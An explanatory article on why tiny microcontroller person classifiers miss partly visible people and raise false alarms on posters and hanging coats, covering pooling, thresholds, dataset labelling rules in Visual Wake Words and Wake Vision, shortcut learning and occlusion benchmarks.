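# Why simple person classifiers fail on partial views, printed photographs and unfamiliar objects

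## How a person classifier turns a picture into an answer

A person classifier is a computer model that determines whether an image contains a person. Small ones run on microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside appliances and sensors. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) describes person detection as the standard vision task for such chips, with uses ranging from controlling heating and lighting to waking a larger, higher-power model when somebody appears. The hardware is modest; the device in *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (2026), for example, has a 64 MHz processor, 256 KB of working memory and a camera with a maximum resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. Espressif's *Person detection example*, a ready-made program for the chip maker's boards, runs a 250 KB neural network.

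Suppose a company builds an occupancy sensor for offices, a camera that turns the heating down when a room is empty. Cui, Zakka and Lee (2025) report in *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* that ordinary camera images are widely used for this purpose. The company's engineers train their classifier on close, full-body photographs of people and on photographs without people, and it is nearly always right on new photographs of the same kind. They then install the sensors in three offices. In the first, a woman is working at a desk, but the camera is mounted low and sees only her legs. The second is empty, but a poster of a man hangs opposite the camera. The third is also empty, but a long coat hangs on a stand. The sensors report the first room empty and the other two occupied. These three errors have different causes, so fixing one may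 not fix the others.

### From pixels to a score

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. Silicon Labs' *Visual Wakeword*, a person classifier published with every layer listed, takes a colour image 96 pixels wide and 96 pixels high. Each pixel has one number each for red, green and blue, so the image contains 27,648 numbers.

The first layer is a convolution. It slides a small filter, three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter at each position. A filter with suitable weights gives a high value at, say, a vertical edge and a low value elsewhere. The first layer has eight filters and produces a coarser grid, 48 by 48, with eight values in each cell. More convolutions follow, each working on the output of the one before. The grid shrinks to 24, 12, 6 and finally 3 cells on a side, while the number of values per cell rises to 256. Engineers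 call these values features. The early features respond to edges and patches of colour, and the late ones respond to larger patterns that occur often in the training photographs.

The network then applies average pooling, which averages each of the 256 features over the nine cells. This produces a single list of 256 numbers for the whole picture, which no longer records where each feature occurred. The step is part of the MobileNet design that Silicon Labs used, which *MobileNets* (2017) introduced for phones and other small devices. With a larger image, 224 pixels on a side, a MobileNet averages over a grid of 7 by 7 cells, as the layer listing in *Inference of Recyclable Objects with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) shows.

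A last layer multiplies the averaged features by weights and adds them up. Since averaging and weighting are both linear, their order makes no difference:

Σₖ wₖ · mean(fₖ) = mean(Σₖ wₖ fₖ)

Here fₖ is feature k, wₖ is its weight, and the mean runs over the cells of the grid. The right-hand side calculates each cell's evidence for "person", then averages it over the cells to get the score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this identity to map the regions that raised a network's score for a class. They also compared averaging with max pooling, which keeps only the strongest cell, so one distinctive part of an object is enough. With averaging, every weak cell lowers the score, so training rewards a network for responding to the whole extent of the object. Two versions of the same network that differed in this step classified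 about equally well, with error rates of 35.0% for averaging and 35.6% for max pooling.

The raw score s, called the logit, can be any number, positive or negative, and the sigmoid function 1/(1+e^(−s)) converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. The Silicon Labs network has two raw scores, one for "person" and one for "no person", and the softmax function converts them into two probabilities that add up to 1. With only two classes, the softmax probability of "person" equals the sigmoid of the "person" score minus the "no person" score.

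### A toy scorer

A much smaller model lets a reader do the sums by hand. Divide the image into a 7×7 grid and give each of the 49 cells one number for person-evidence: 0 where nothing looks like part of a person, 1 where something plainly does. Let m be the mean over all 49 cells. Then

s = 10m − 2

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

and the answer is "person" if p is 0.5 or more. All of these numbers are invented for illustration. Nobody measured them on a real network.

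A full body photographed close up fills 25 cells with evidence 1, which gives m = 25/49 = 0.51, a logit of s = 3.10 and p = 0.96. A bare room has no evidence, so s = −2 and p = 0.12. The answer changes from "no person" to "person" at s = 0, where m = 0.2, or 9.8 cells' worth of evidence. It therefore takes at least ten full cells to get the answer "person", whether they form a body or are scattered across the picture.

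*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a working network, BagNet, that also ignores how the parts of an image are arranged. It scores small square patches separately and averages the scores. With patches 33 pixels wide, about the width of one cell when a 7×7 grid covers a 224-pixel image, it put the right category among its top five for 87.6% of test images on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories.

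Ordinary networks are less strict, since their cells draw on larger, overlapping areas and can register, to varying degrees, how parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept local detail but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-16, an older standard network, scored 79.4% on the scrambled versions against 90.1% on the originals, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of an image. The experiments did not include microcontroller-sized person classifiers, so we can only infer from those classifiers' design how closely the toy resembles them.

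### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Somebody must set a threshold to turn the probability into an answer. The classifier can then miss a person who is there, like the woman at the desk, or raise a false alarm by reporting a person who isn't, as with the poster and the coat. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns that 0.5 is a poor threshold when one kind of error is more serious than the other, or when one class is much rarer. In the toy scorer, a threshold of 0.9 requires 21 full cells for the answer "person", while a threshold of 0.3 requires only six. The lower threshold catches more people who are partly out of view, but it also lets through more objects that look like people.

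For an occupancy sensor, a false alarm wastes energy, and a miss leaves someone in a cold or dark room. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors. *Long-Term field testing of the accuracy and HVAC energy savings potential* describes 20 months of trials with commercial presence sensors in a Texas house. Overall accuracy was 83.8% and the false alarm rate was 12.8%, but the miss rate was 47.4%. It rose to nearly 100% around midnight because the sensors could not detect people lying still in bed. The page does not describe these sensors as cameras, but overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate in any detector. A presentation from Stony Brook University lists a much stricter target of at most two misses a year in a home, from a US government research programme on occupancy sensing.

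The share of images that contain a person also affects how often a "yes" is right. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of people and raises a false alarm on 10% of images without people. If half the images contain a person, a "yes" is right nine times in ten. In a storeroom where one image in a hundred contains a person, a "yes" from the same classifier is right one time in twelve. This is one reason to distrust confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to its own answer. Warden points out in *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* that a network's outputs are not true probabilities, since they rest on the assumption that each class turns up as often in use as it did in training. The toy's confidence for a full body is 0.96, but only a count of real cases could show whether such answers are right 96% of the time.

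### What training settles and what it leaves open

Nobody writes the filter weights by hand. Engineers collect images, attach a label to each ("person" or "no person"), and let an optimisation program find weights that make the labels come out right. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the procedure empirical risk minimisation. For n labelled images, the program looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss:

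(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss is a penalty for each image. A common choice, the logistic loss, is −ln p when the label is "person" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "no person". The toy's answer to a full body has a loss of 0.04 if the label is "person" and 3.15 if it is "no person", because the logistic loss is large for confident errors. At each step the program takes some of the images, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The Silicon Labs training script goes through its image collection 50 times.

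Training minimises the classifier's average loss over a collection of photographs, so images outside the collection don't affect that average. Suppose the collection has no pictures of legs alone. Two classifiers could give identical outputs on every training photograph, and so have the same average loss, even if one gives legs under a desk a probability of 0.9 of being a person and the other gives 0.1. Which of the two training produces depends on the network's design, its starting weights and what it learned from the images in the collection.

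Engineers usually check the result on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. This guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its examples. The theory behind the check assumes that training and test images are drawn independently from the training distribution, which is the mix of images, in particular proportions, that the training set came from. In the textbook, generalisation means performance on fresh examples from that distribution. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) says the theory's assumption rarely holds in practice.

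A classifier's overall accuracy can hide much weaker results on some groups of pictures. The person classifiers of Banbury and colleagues reached about 85% accuracy on the full test set. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both misses and false alarms, was 0.91 for people who filled more than 60% of the frame and 0.59 for people who filled less than 10%. The training set had left out people who covered less than 5% of the picture. High accuracy also does not guarantee that a system can flag unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training. Their ability to detect unfamiliar inputs improved with accuracy at first, then declined as more advanced training raised accuracy further.

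A test meant to predict behaviour in an office would need office conditions. In a review of test methods for occupancy sensors, the U.S. Department of Energy suggests using defined obstructions, such as a desk or a bathroom stall, and sources of stimuli that might falsely trigger the sensor.

### Sorting the legs, the coat and the poster

Each of the three office scenes is an out-of-distribution input, one of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. Researchers distinguish two main types of shift away from the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(X), while the labelling rule, P(Y|X), stays the same, where X is the image and Y is its correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images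 and used at night, when the pictures are darker but a car should still be labelled a car. In semantic shift, the image shows a kind of thing that the training labels did not cover.

A picture of a woman's legs under a desk is an example of covariate shift, because it looks unlike the training photographs but still contains a person, so the right answer is "yes". *COOkeD* (2025) follows a convention that still counts such images as in-distribution, because a classifier ought to be able to handle them. By that standard, a sensor that refused to answer would also have failed.

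The coat is an example of semantic shift, since nobody gave the classifier examples of coats on stands. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, say a model should make no prediction for an input from a new class, which here would mean answering "unknown". This is less clear-cut for a yes-or-no classifier than for one that names objects, because "no person" is a true description of a coat. In the office, either "no" or "unknown" is acceptable, but "yes" is not.

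The correct answer for the poster depends on what the system is for. An occupancy sensor that controls heating should answer "no", because a poster does not show that anyone is in the room. A program that searches a photo library for pictures of people should answer "yes" to the same image. Definitions of semantic shift differ, but the one used in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) fits this case well, where the images stay the same and the correct label changes. If the sensor's engineers trained its classifier on a photo collection whose annotators marked posters as people, the classifier could reproduce those labels perfectly and still cause an empty room to be heated.

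## What the training photographs and labels teach

The office sensor's engineers had to define "person" before they could train anything. The definition depends on both the labelling rule and the choice of photographs, since a rule about posters has no effect on a collection without posters. Visual Wake Words and Wake Vision, two public collections made for classifiers small enough to run on microcontrollers, define "person" differently, and networks trained on them have different weaknesses.

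### How small a person can be

*Visual Wake Words Dataset* (Chowdhery, Warden and colleagues, 2019) relabelled COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes in which annotators had already drawn boxes around 91 types of object. ImageNet was unsuitable because it has no "person" category. A script reduced COCO's boxes to one label per photograph, which was 1 if at least one person's box covers more than 0.5% of the image and 0 if the image contains no person. About 47% of the 115,000 photographs were labelled 1. Networks that fit into 250 KB of memory then reached 85–90% accuracy.

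In an image 96 pixels on a side, half a per cent is 46 pixels, a square of about seven by seven. The rule doesn't cover photographs whose only people are smaller than that. According to Banbury and colleagues, who made Wake Vision, the collection leaves such photographs out. The script's documentation, which Code Climate reproduces, says only that the script filters out small boxes. If it dropped the box but kept the photograph, a picture of a distant walker would be labelled "no person".

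Later users disagree on the threshold. The command printed in the original paper sets it to 0.005, or 0.5%, and *MicroNets* (2020), a study of networks for microcontrollers, gives the same figure. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a standard test for machine learning on small devices, gives 2.5%, and a comment in the loading code on Code Climate gives 5%. Two teams could therefore report accuracy on Visual Wake Words after training with different thresholds for labelling a person.

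Wake Vision's 5% threshold comes to about 21 by 21 pixels in the same small image. Banbury and colleagues had tried 0.5% and found that it made their models disproportionately worse in other settings. Their explanation is that a person that small can't be made out in an already small image, so the network is trained to find something it has no way to detect.

They use the size of the box as a stand-in for distance, but a hand at the edge of the frame also has a small box, even when its owner is standing next to the camera. Wake Vision's filter also removes people outside a central crop of the picture. A rule meant to remove distant figures therefore probably removes some partial views too, which the camera under the desk captures most often.

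### Feet, posters and light switches

Wake Vision takes its photographs and labels from Open Images, a collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Some Open Images labels name only what a picture contains. A machine proposed these labels, and people have checked many of them. Other labels come with a box showing where the object is, and people have verified all of these. The box labels form a hierarchy in which "woman" is a kind of person and "human hand" is a part of a person.

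By default, Wake Vision counts a face, a head or a whole body as a person. It also counts eleven smaller parts, including hands, feet, legs, hair and beards, but whoever builds the dataset can change that setting. Banbury and colleagues give the example of a camera that controls a room's lights, which should count a foot as a person because the lights ought to stay on when somebody is only partly in the frame. A camera that wakes a computer perhaps should not, because the computer would switch on whenever a foot came into view. As with the poster, the correct label depends on the use, so collecting more photographs cannot settle whether a foot should count. Wake Vision's default suits cameras that control lights or office heating.

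Visual Wake Words has no separate rule for body parts or depictions of people. It relies on what COCO's annotators boxed as a person, and as far as Banbury and colleagues know, it contains no depictions.

Open Images flags boxes that contain depictions, and Wake Vision offers two ways to use the flag. A builder can leave flagged pictures out, which makes training easier, or keep them with the label "no person", which should make the classifier more resistant to posters. The default is to keep them, although one sentence in Banbury and colleagues' 2026 journal version seems to contradict this by listing images that contain only depicted people among those the filter removes. The image counts show that the test set, at least, keeps them. Its 978 depictions of people, 1,101 depictions of other things and 25,802 pictures with no depiction add up to 27,881, the number of non-person images. The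 counts for the validation set, which engineers use for checks during development, add up in the same way.

In the toy scorer, a life-size poster can score as high as a full body. If the engineers label the poster "no person", that high score produces a large loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower the score. If they label it "person", the loss is close to zero, and training does not correct the mistake. If they leave the poster out, the classifier's scores for posters depend only on the other photographs.

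### When the labels are wrong

A default rule helps only where the flags are right. Banbury and colleagues checked 500 images from each test set by hand and found 39 wrong labels in Visual Wake Words and 34 in an early version of Wake Vision. Thirteen of the 34 were depictions without a flag, so Wake Vision had labelled them as people. At Wake Vision's error rate, a perfect classifier would have scored only about 93%.

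A labelling company then rechecked the validation and test images. Three people looked at each of 70,898 images, at a total cost of about $7,090, and the estimated error rate fell to 2.2%. The labelling form had options for depictions and reflections but none for body parts, so labellers who saw only a foot had to decide for themselves whether it was a person.

Doing the same for six million training images would have cost about $600,000, so the training labels stayed as they were. Wake Vision has two training sets, each divided equally between images with and without people. The larger, with 5.76 million images, uses the image-level labels and has an estimated label error rate of 15.2%. The smaller, with 1.25 million, uses the human-verified boxes and has a label error rate of about 6.8%. A small network reached 80.80% accuracy after training on the large set and 84.89% after training on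 the small one. Training on the large set and then the small one gave 85.72%. A participant in a 2025 competition later reduced the large set's label error rate to 9.8% with an automatic correction method.

Small networks lose more accuracy from bad labels than large ones do. When Banbury and colleagues flipped labels at random until about 15% were wrong, their smallest network lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy and their largest lost 0.5. They chose new labels to flip on every pass through the data, and they note that errors that stay the same from pass to pass would probably do more harm. Unflagged posters are errors that stay the same, and they all bias the network in the same direction, whereas random flips partly cancel out.

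### Where the two collections lead to different errors

Across four families of small networks, training on Wake Vision raised accuracy on the Wake Vision test set by up to 6.6 percentage points compared with training on Visual Wake Words. The advantage was smaller on the Visual Wake Words test set, where a MobileNetV2 network scored 88.6% after training on Wake Vision and 88.3% after training on Visual Wake Words. The smallest network in the comparison, which takes up less than 8 KB, did worse on that test set after training on Wake Vision (65.6%) than after training on Visual Wake Words (70.7%). Banbury and colleagues suspect that it lacked the capacity to handle the slight difference between the two collections.

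They also split the test images into subsets and scored each subset. The scores below are averages over three networks trained on each collection.

| Subset of the test set | Images | F1, trained on Wake Vision | F1, trained on Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person fills over 60% of the frame | 16,333 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Person fills 10–60% | 6,876 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Person fills under 10% | 1,140 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
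| Dark images | 9,420 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Normal lighting | 43,010 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Bright images | 3,332 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Depictions of people | 978 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Depictions of other things | 1,101 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| No depiction | 25,802 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The small figures in the third row show the effect of the labelling rule. Visual Wake Words accepts people a tenth the size of the smallest in Wake Vision, and networks trained on it are better at finding such small people but slightly worse at almost everything else. In a separate experiment, enlarging the input image improved detection of distant people far more than widening the network did, although the two changes had similar effects on overall accuracy.

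The depiction scores are harder to interpret. The usual formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of people correctly reported, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Banbury and colleagues describe all three depiction subsets as images without people. In such a subset TP is zero, so F1 for the answer "person" can't be 0.71. The scores must come from some other calculation, which the paper does not spell out.

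The class being scored may be "no person". Every answer of "no person" is then correct, and the formula becomes F1 = 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of images that the classifier rightly rejects. A score of 0.71 would mean r = 0.55, or false alarms on 45% of the depicted people, compared with 51% for networks trained on Visual Wake Words. The score may instead be a form of F1 that pools all the answers and equals plain accuracy, in which case the false alarm rates would be 29% and 34%. If the calculation included photographs of real people, neither set of estimates holds. Training on labelled depictions seems to have helped a little, but a builder can't work out from the published score how often a poster would keep the heating on.

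Wake Vision scored as high or higher on 13 of 16 subsets. Besides distant people, it scored slightly lower on people whose age or gender the annotators had marked as unknown (0.71 against 0.74 for age, 0.77 against 0.78 for gender). Those groups may well contain many people seen from behind, far away or in part, since their age and gender are hard to judge. The dataset records which images show body parts, but the published results don't include a separate score for them. The closest available estimate for legs under a desk is therefore a guess based on the "unknown" groups.

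All of these images came from Flickr, where people post pictures they think worth sharing, usually well lit and well framed. Banbury and colleagues therefore also tested their networks on three outside collections, one of street scenes from a moving car and two of overhead surveillance images. The larger surveillance collection has 5,265 images with people and 1,338 without. Networks trained on Wake Vision generally beat those trained on Visual Wake Words on all three, by margins that varied between collections. That supports using the newer collection, but it doesn't show that the networks are reliable on surveillance images.

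### Several rules fit the same photographs

Even when all the labels are correct, classifiers with the same training loss can classify pictures outside the collection differently. The table lists three hypothetical rules that each sort all the engineers' training photographs correctly.

| Rule | Training photographs | Legs under desk | Poster | Coat on stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living person is in view | all correct | yes | no | no |
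| There is a head above shoulders | all correct | no | yes | no |
| There is a tall, upright shape covered in cloth | all correct | no | yes | yes |

The engineers wanted the classifier to learn the first rule. The third would produce exactly the errors seen in the three offices, but the training loss does not favour either one. A cue that is easy to compute from small patches, such as the texture of cloth, can lower the loss as much as a subtler one.

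In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts, meaning rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. An ordinary test set seldom exposes shortcuts because its photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. If everyone in the training photographs has a head and wears clothes, so does everyone in the test photographs.

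The best-known example involves the tench, a freshwater fish. The blog AI Weirdness recounts how researchers at the University of Tübingen trained a network to name objects and then had it mark the parts of each image that mattered most to its answer. For the tench, it marked human fingers against a green background. The labels were correct, but most of the tench photographs in the training set showed anglers holding up their catch, so fingers were good evidence of a tench. An image generator trained on the same collection produced men holding something green and speckled, with greatly exaggerated fingers.

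The coat could be a similar case. In photographs that people take of one another, clothes are nearly always being worn. Treating cloth as evidence of a person will therefore rarely cause errors in training, unless the engineers add pictures of wardrobes, laundry and coat stands.

### Backgrounds, textures and a doubtful tank

Classifiers can also use backgrounds as shortcuts. For *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks could often identify the object from its background alone. When the researchers picked the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5% of the images, even though the object was in plain view. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background. Similarly, an occupancy sensor's classifier that has learned to associate people with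 offices might label an empty desk "person".

The evidence on texture is more disputed. Brendel and Bethge's scrambled photographs had already shown that an older network could classify images without much information about shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested networks and people on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 22% of a standard network's matched the shape, compared with about 96% of people's. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on pictures repainted in the styles of various artists, which made texture useless as a clue, the network's share rose to about 81%. The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training images. Training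 with hidden image regions applies the same reasoning, and stops a network from depending on any one part of the body.

Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that testing a network on images with two conflicting cues shows which cue it favours, but is a poor measure of how much it depends on either. Instead, they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and recorded how far performance fell. By this measure, the networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced that dependence. The two accounts have similar implications for the coat. Its sleeve, collar and hanging hem are small pieces of outline as well as patches of cloth, and neither account requires the network to check that the pieces form a body.

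Many introductions use a different story, in which an army trains a network to spot tanks but the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no original source for any of them. The versions contradict one another on what the network was meant to find (camouflaged tanks, Russian rather than American tanks, or real tanks among plywood ones) and on what it learned instead (the weather, the angle of the shadows, or how the film was developed). The page traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s.

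It also corrects a popular story about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The network existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to test whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its answers. Neither story is evidence of how often shortcuts arise by accident, and the tench example is better evidence because nobody planned it.

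### What an average hides

Shortcuts survive partly because the usual way of reporting results gives little weight to the images that would reveal them. Suppose a person classifier is right on 97% of ordinary photographs, which make up 95% of the test set, and on 60% of partial views, which make up the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.2%

which is less than two points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs. In a test set of 10,000 images, the 9,500 ordinary ones produce 285 errors and the 500 partial views produce 200. One image in twenty accounts for about two errors in five.

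Trying to raise the average also misdirects effort. Raising accuracy on ordinary photographs by one point adds 0.95 points to the average, while accuracy on partial views would have to rise by 19 points to add as much. A team trying to raise the average will therefore usually work on the ordinary photographs, and it could even raise the average to 97% by deleting the partial views from the test.

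The proportions change once the sensor is on the wall. If the camera is mounted low and half its images are partial views, the same classifier's accuracy falls from 95.2% to 78.5%. An engineer could have estimated the lower figure before installation from the accuracy on each subset and a rough idea of what the camera would see, but not from the overall accuracy alone.

Testing a classifier on a small subset of images gives an imprecise result. An accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about four percentage points when measured on 500 images, and about 14 when measured on 50. Testing on a subset is also possible only if someone has thought of that subset and labelled it. Wake Vision can be used to test classifiers on depictions because Open Images annotators had flagged them years earlier, but it groups a coat on a stand with all the other images among the 25,802 in its test set that show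 neither a person nor a depiction. A classifier could fail on every coat in that group and its score for the group would barely change.

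## Why part of a person may be missed

In the first office, the camera sees a woman's legs under a desk and the sensor reports an empty room. Suppose the legs fill five cells of the toy scorer's grid, and each of those cells gets the full evidence of 1. The mean over all 49 cells is then 5/49, or 0.10, so

s = 10 × 5/49 − 2 = −0.98

p = 1/(1 + e^0.98) = 0.27

and the answer is "no person". The five cells have the highest evidence that a cell can have. The scorer misses the legs because the other 44 cells have none and pull the mean down.

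Five cells is about right for a pair of lower legs. In *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022) adapt a rule that doctors use to assess burns. They estimate that the legs make up 36% of the body area visible in a picture, half of it below the knee. A full body fills 25 cells of the toy's grid, so the lower legs would fill four or five and the whole legs nine. If a desk hides everything above the hips, even the nine leg cells give only p = 0.46, and the toy misses the person. If the desk hides the legs instead, the other 16 cells give p = 0.78, and the toy detects the person.

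When an obstacle partly hides a pedestrian in a street photograph, the upper body usually stays in view. Gilroy and colleagues cite an analysis of one collection, Caltech Pedestrian, that found a strong tendency of this kind. A network trained on such pictures gets many examples of heads and shoulders without legs, but few of legs alone. Labels that count a leg as a person, as Wake Vision's do by default, help only if the collection contains enough pictures of legs alone.

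The toy model also gives legs full evidence, whereas a network trained only on full-body photographs may treat them as weak evidence. If each leg cell had an evidence value of 0.4, legs would have to fill 25 cells for the model to answer "person", so moving the camera closer might not be enough.

### Scoring by the strongest cell

The toy classifier would detect the legs if it used its strongest cell instead of the mean. The score would then be s = 10 × 1 − 2 = 8, and p would be above 0.99. A single hand or shoe would also be enough for a detection.

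So would a single mistake. Suppose that in an empty room each cell has a 1% chance of looking like part of a person, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 49 cells does so is

1 − 0.99⁴⁹ = 0.39

so the strongest-cell rule raises a false alarm on 39% of pictures of empty rooms. The averaging rule needs ten such cells at once, which would happen less than once in a billion pictures. Real mistakes are not independent, since a coat on a stand fills several neighbouring cells, but that makes the coat a problem for both rules.

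Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would also detect the legs, but a coat whose sleeves fill five cells would then cause a false alarm. Neither change helps the scorer distinguish a leg from trousers hung over a chair. That requires better evidence from the individual cells.

### What the obstacle adds

An obstacle in front of a person, known as an occluder, can hide visible information and also add distracting patterns to the picture. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026), which presents a method for recognising partly hidden objects, distinguishes these two effects. The toy includes only the loss of information, because its evidence never drops below 0. In a real network, weights can be negative, and a desk front may count as evidence of an empty office. If 20 cells of desk each had an evidence of −0.1, the woman's probability would fall from 0.27 to 0.20, although the same amount of leg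 would be visible.

To separate the two effects, Gijzen and colleagues took a network trained on unobstructed pictures of cars and covered parts of the test pictures with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or grey covering the same area. Maps of the regions that most influenced the network showed that this was because it often relied on the vegetation or rubble itself. With grey patches, it still relied on the visible parts of the car.

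The pattern on a covering object misleads some networks more than others. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) pasted boxes over more than half of each object. ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network, named 57.4% of the objects correctly with black boxes, but only 26.7% with zebra-striped boxes. For Swin, a transformer, the figures were 78.5% and 76.2%. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others, which may allow it to give less weight to patches where something covers the object. Desks and plants get in the way by chance, unlike patterns that people choose to hide from a sensor.

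Truncation occurs when the edge of the frame cuts a person off. If the camera is so low that the top of the picture ends at a woman's knees, her body above the knees is out of view, but no object is hiding it. Software that finds and masks obstacles can't help, because there is no distracting pattern to remove. Training on incomplete bodies might help, though the result can depend on where the edge falls.

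### One row of pixels

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) measured how little of an object people need to see to recognise it. They made increasingly small or blurry patches from ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object, and showed them to about 14,000 people online. Each participant saw only one patch from each photograph. A patch counted as a minimal image if at least half of its viewers recognised it but fewer than half recognised any of five slightly reduced versions.

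Across the 3,553 patches in their experiment, Ullman and colleagues found that the share of viewers who recognised the object fell by an average of 0.57 between a minimal image and its least recognisable reduced version. On the crops used to compare people with computer models, the fall was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for the models, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*.

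That comparison used crops at the limit of human recognition. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, instead looked for the places where networks fail. They had three standard networks classify every square crop of a given size from 500 ImageNet photographs. They checked whether moving the crop by one pixel or shrinking it by two pixels changed the answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among the network's top five.

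Such changes were common, and ResNet was the most sensitive of the three. Among crops a fifth as wide as the picture's shorter side, almost 8% had a slightly smaller version that changed ResNet's result. The figure was still almost 2% for crops four-fifths as wide, which contain most of the scene. About half of the changes corrected a wrong result. For one small crop in 250, every way of shrinking it by two pixels changed the result.

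The alterations affected people less than they affected the networks. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 of the crops and their altered versions to separate groups of 20 people, whose success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points on average. The networks' confidence in the correct category differed by 56 points.

A network that pools its features over the whole picture is nearly immune to small shifts of an object against a blank background. In a small network with pictures 12 pixels wide, 75% of these one-pixel shifts changed the answer when the pooling regions were small, and about 10% did when they were large. Shifting the crop has a larger effect because it removes a row of pixels at one edge and adds a new row at the other. Even with large pooling regions, a one-pixel shift changed the answer for about 65% of 12-pixel crops. A sensor knocked slightly out of position changes the picture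 in the same way as shifting the crop.

The toy scorer can't reproduce such jumps. Losing one row of pixels would hardly change its mean, so its answer would flip only if the score were already close to the threshold. The networks in the experiment date from 2014 to 2016 and named objects rather than detecting people. The experiment shows that a partial view can change a network's answer for reasons other than the amount of the object in view, but not how often this would affect an office sensor.

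### Accuracy as more of the object disappears

Results for partly hidden people are hard to compare because collections define the degree of occlusion differently. By the definitions listed in Gilroy and colleagues' paper, a pedestrian with 38% of the body hidden has low occlusion in EuroCity Persons and heavy occlusion in CityPersons. The percentages also depend on estimates. CityPersons annotators, for example, had to estimate where a hidden head or feet would be before calculating how much of the body was hidden.

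Kassaw and colleagues built a benchmark called IRUO (Image Recognition Under Occlusion) from videos in which annotators had already labeled each object as unobstructed, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. It has about 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object, including people. The networks they tested were trained on ImageNet and then only on unobstructed IRUO images, so the benchmark measures how well they recognize partly hidden objects when the second stage of training included none.

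Twenty people each classified 200 images from a subset of 552. The researchers excluded two people whose results were unusually poor. Human and network accuracy on the subset was as follows.

| | Type | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B, trained with Mixup | transformer | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
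| ViT-B | transformer | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | convolutional | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% |
| CompositionalNet | part-based | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% |

The best transformer came close to human accuracy. It scored two to three points lower than people on hidden objects, but this gap could be chance, because the subset had only 184 images at each level, which gives the transformer's scores a margin of error of about six points. The subset also excluded small and blurred pictures. On the full test set of 26,400 images, the transformer's accuracy fell from 89.4% with nothing hidden to 59.7% with more than half hidden, while ResNeXt-50's fell from 81.1% to 49.6%.

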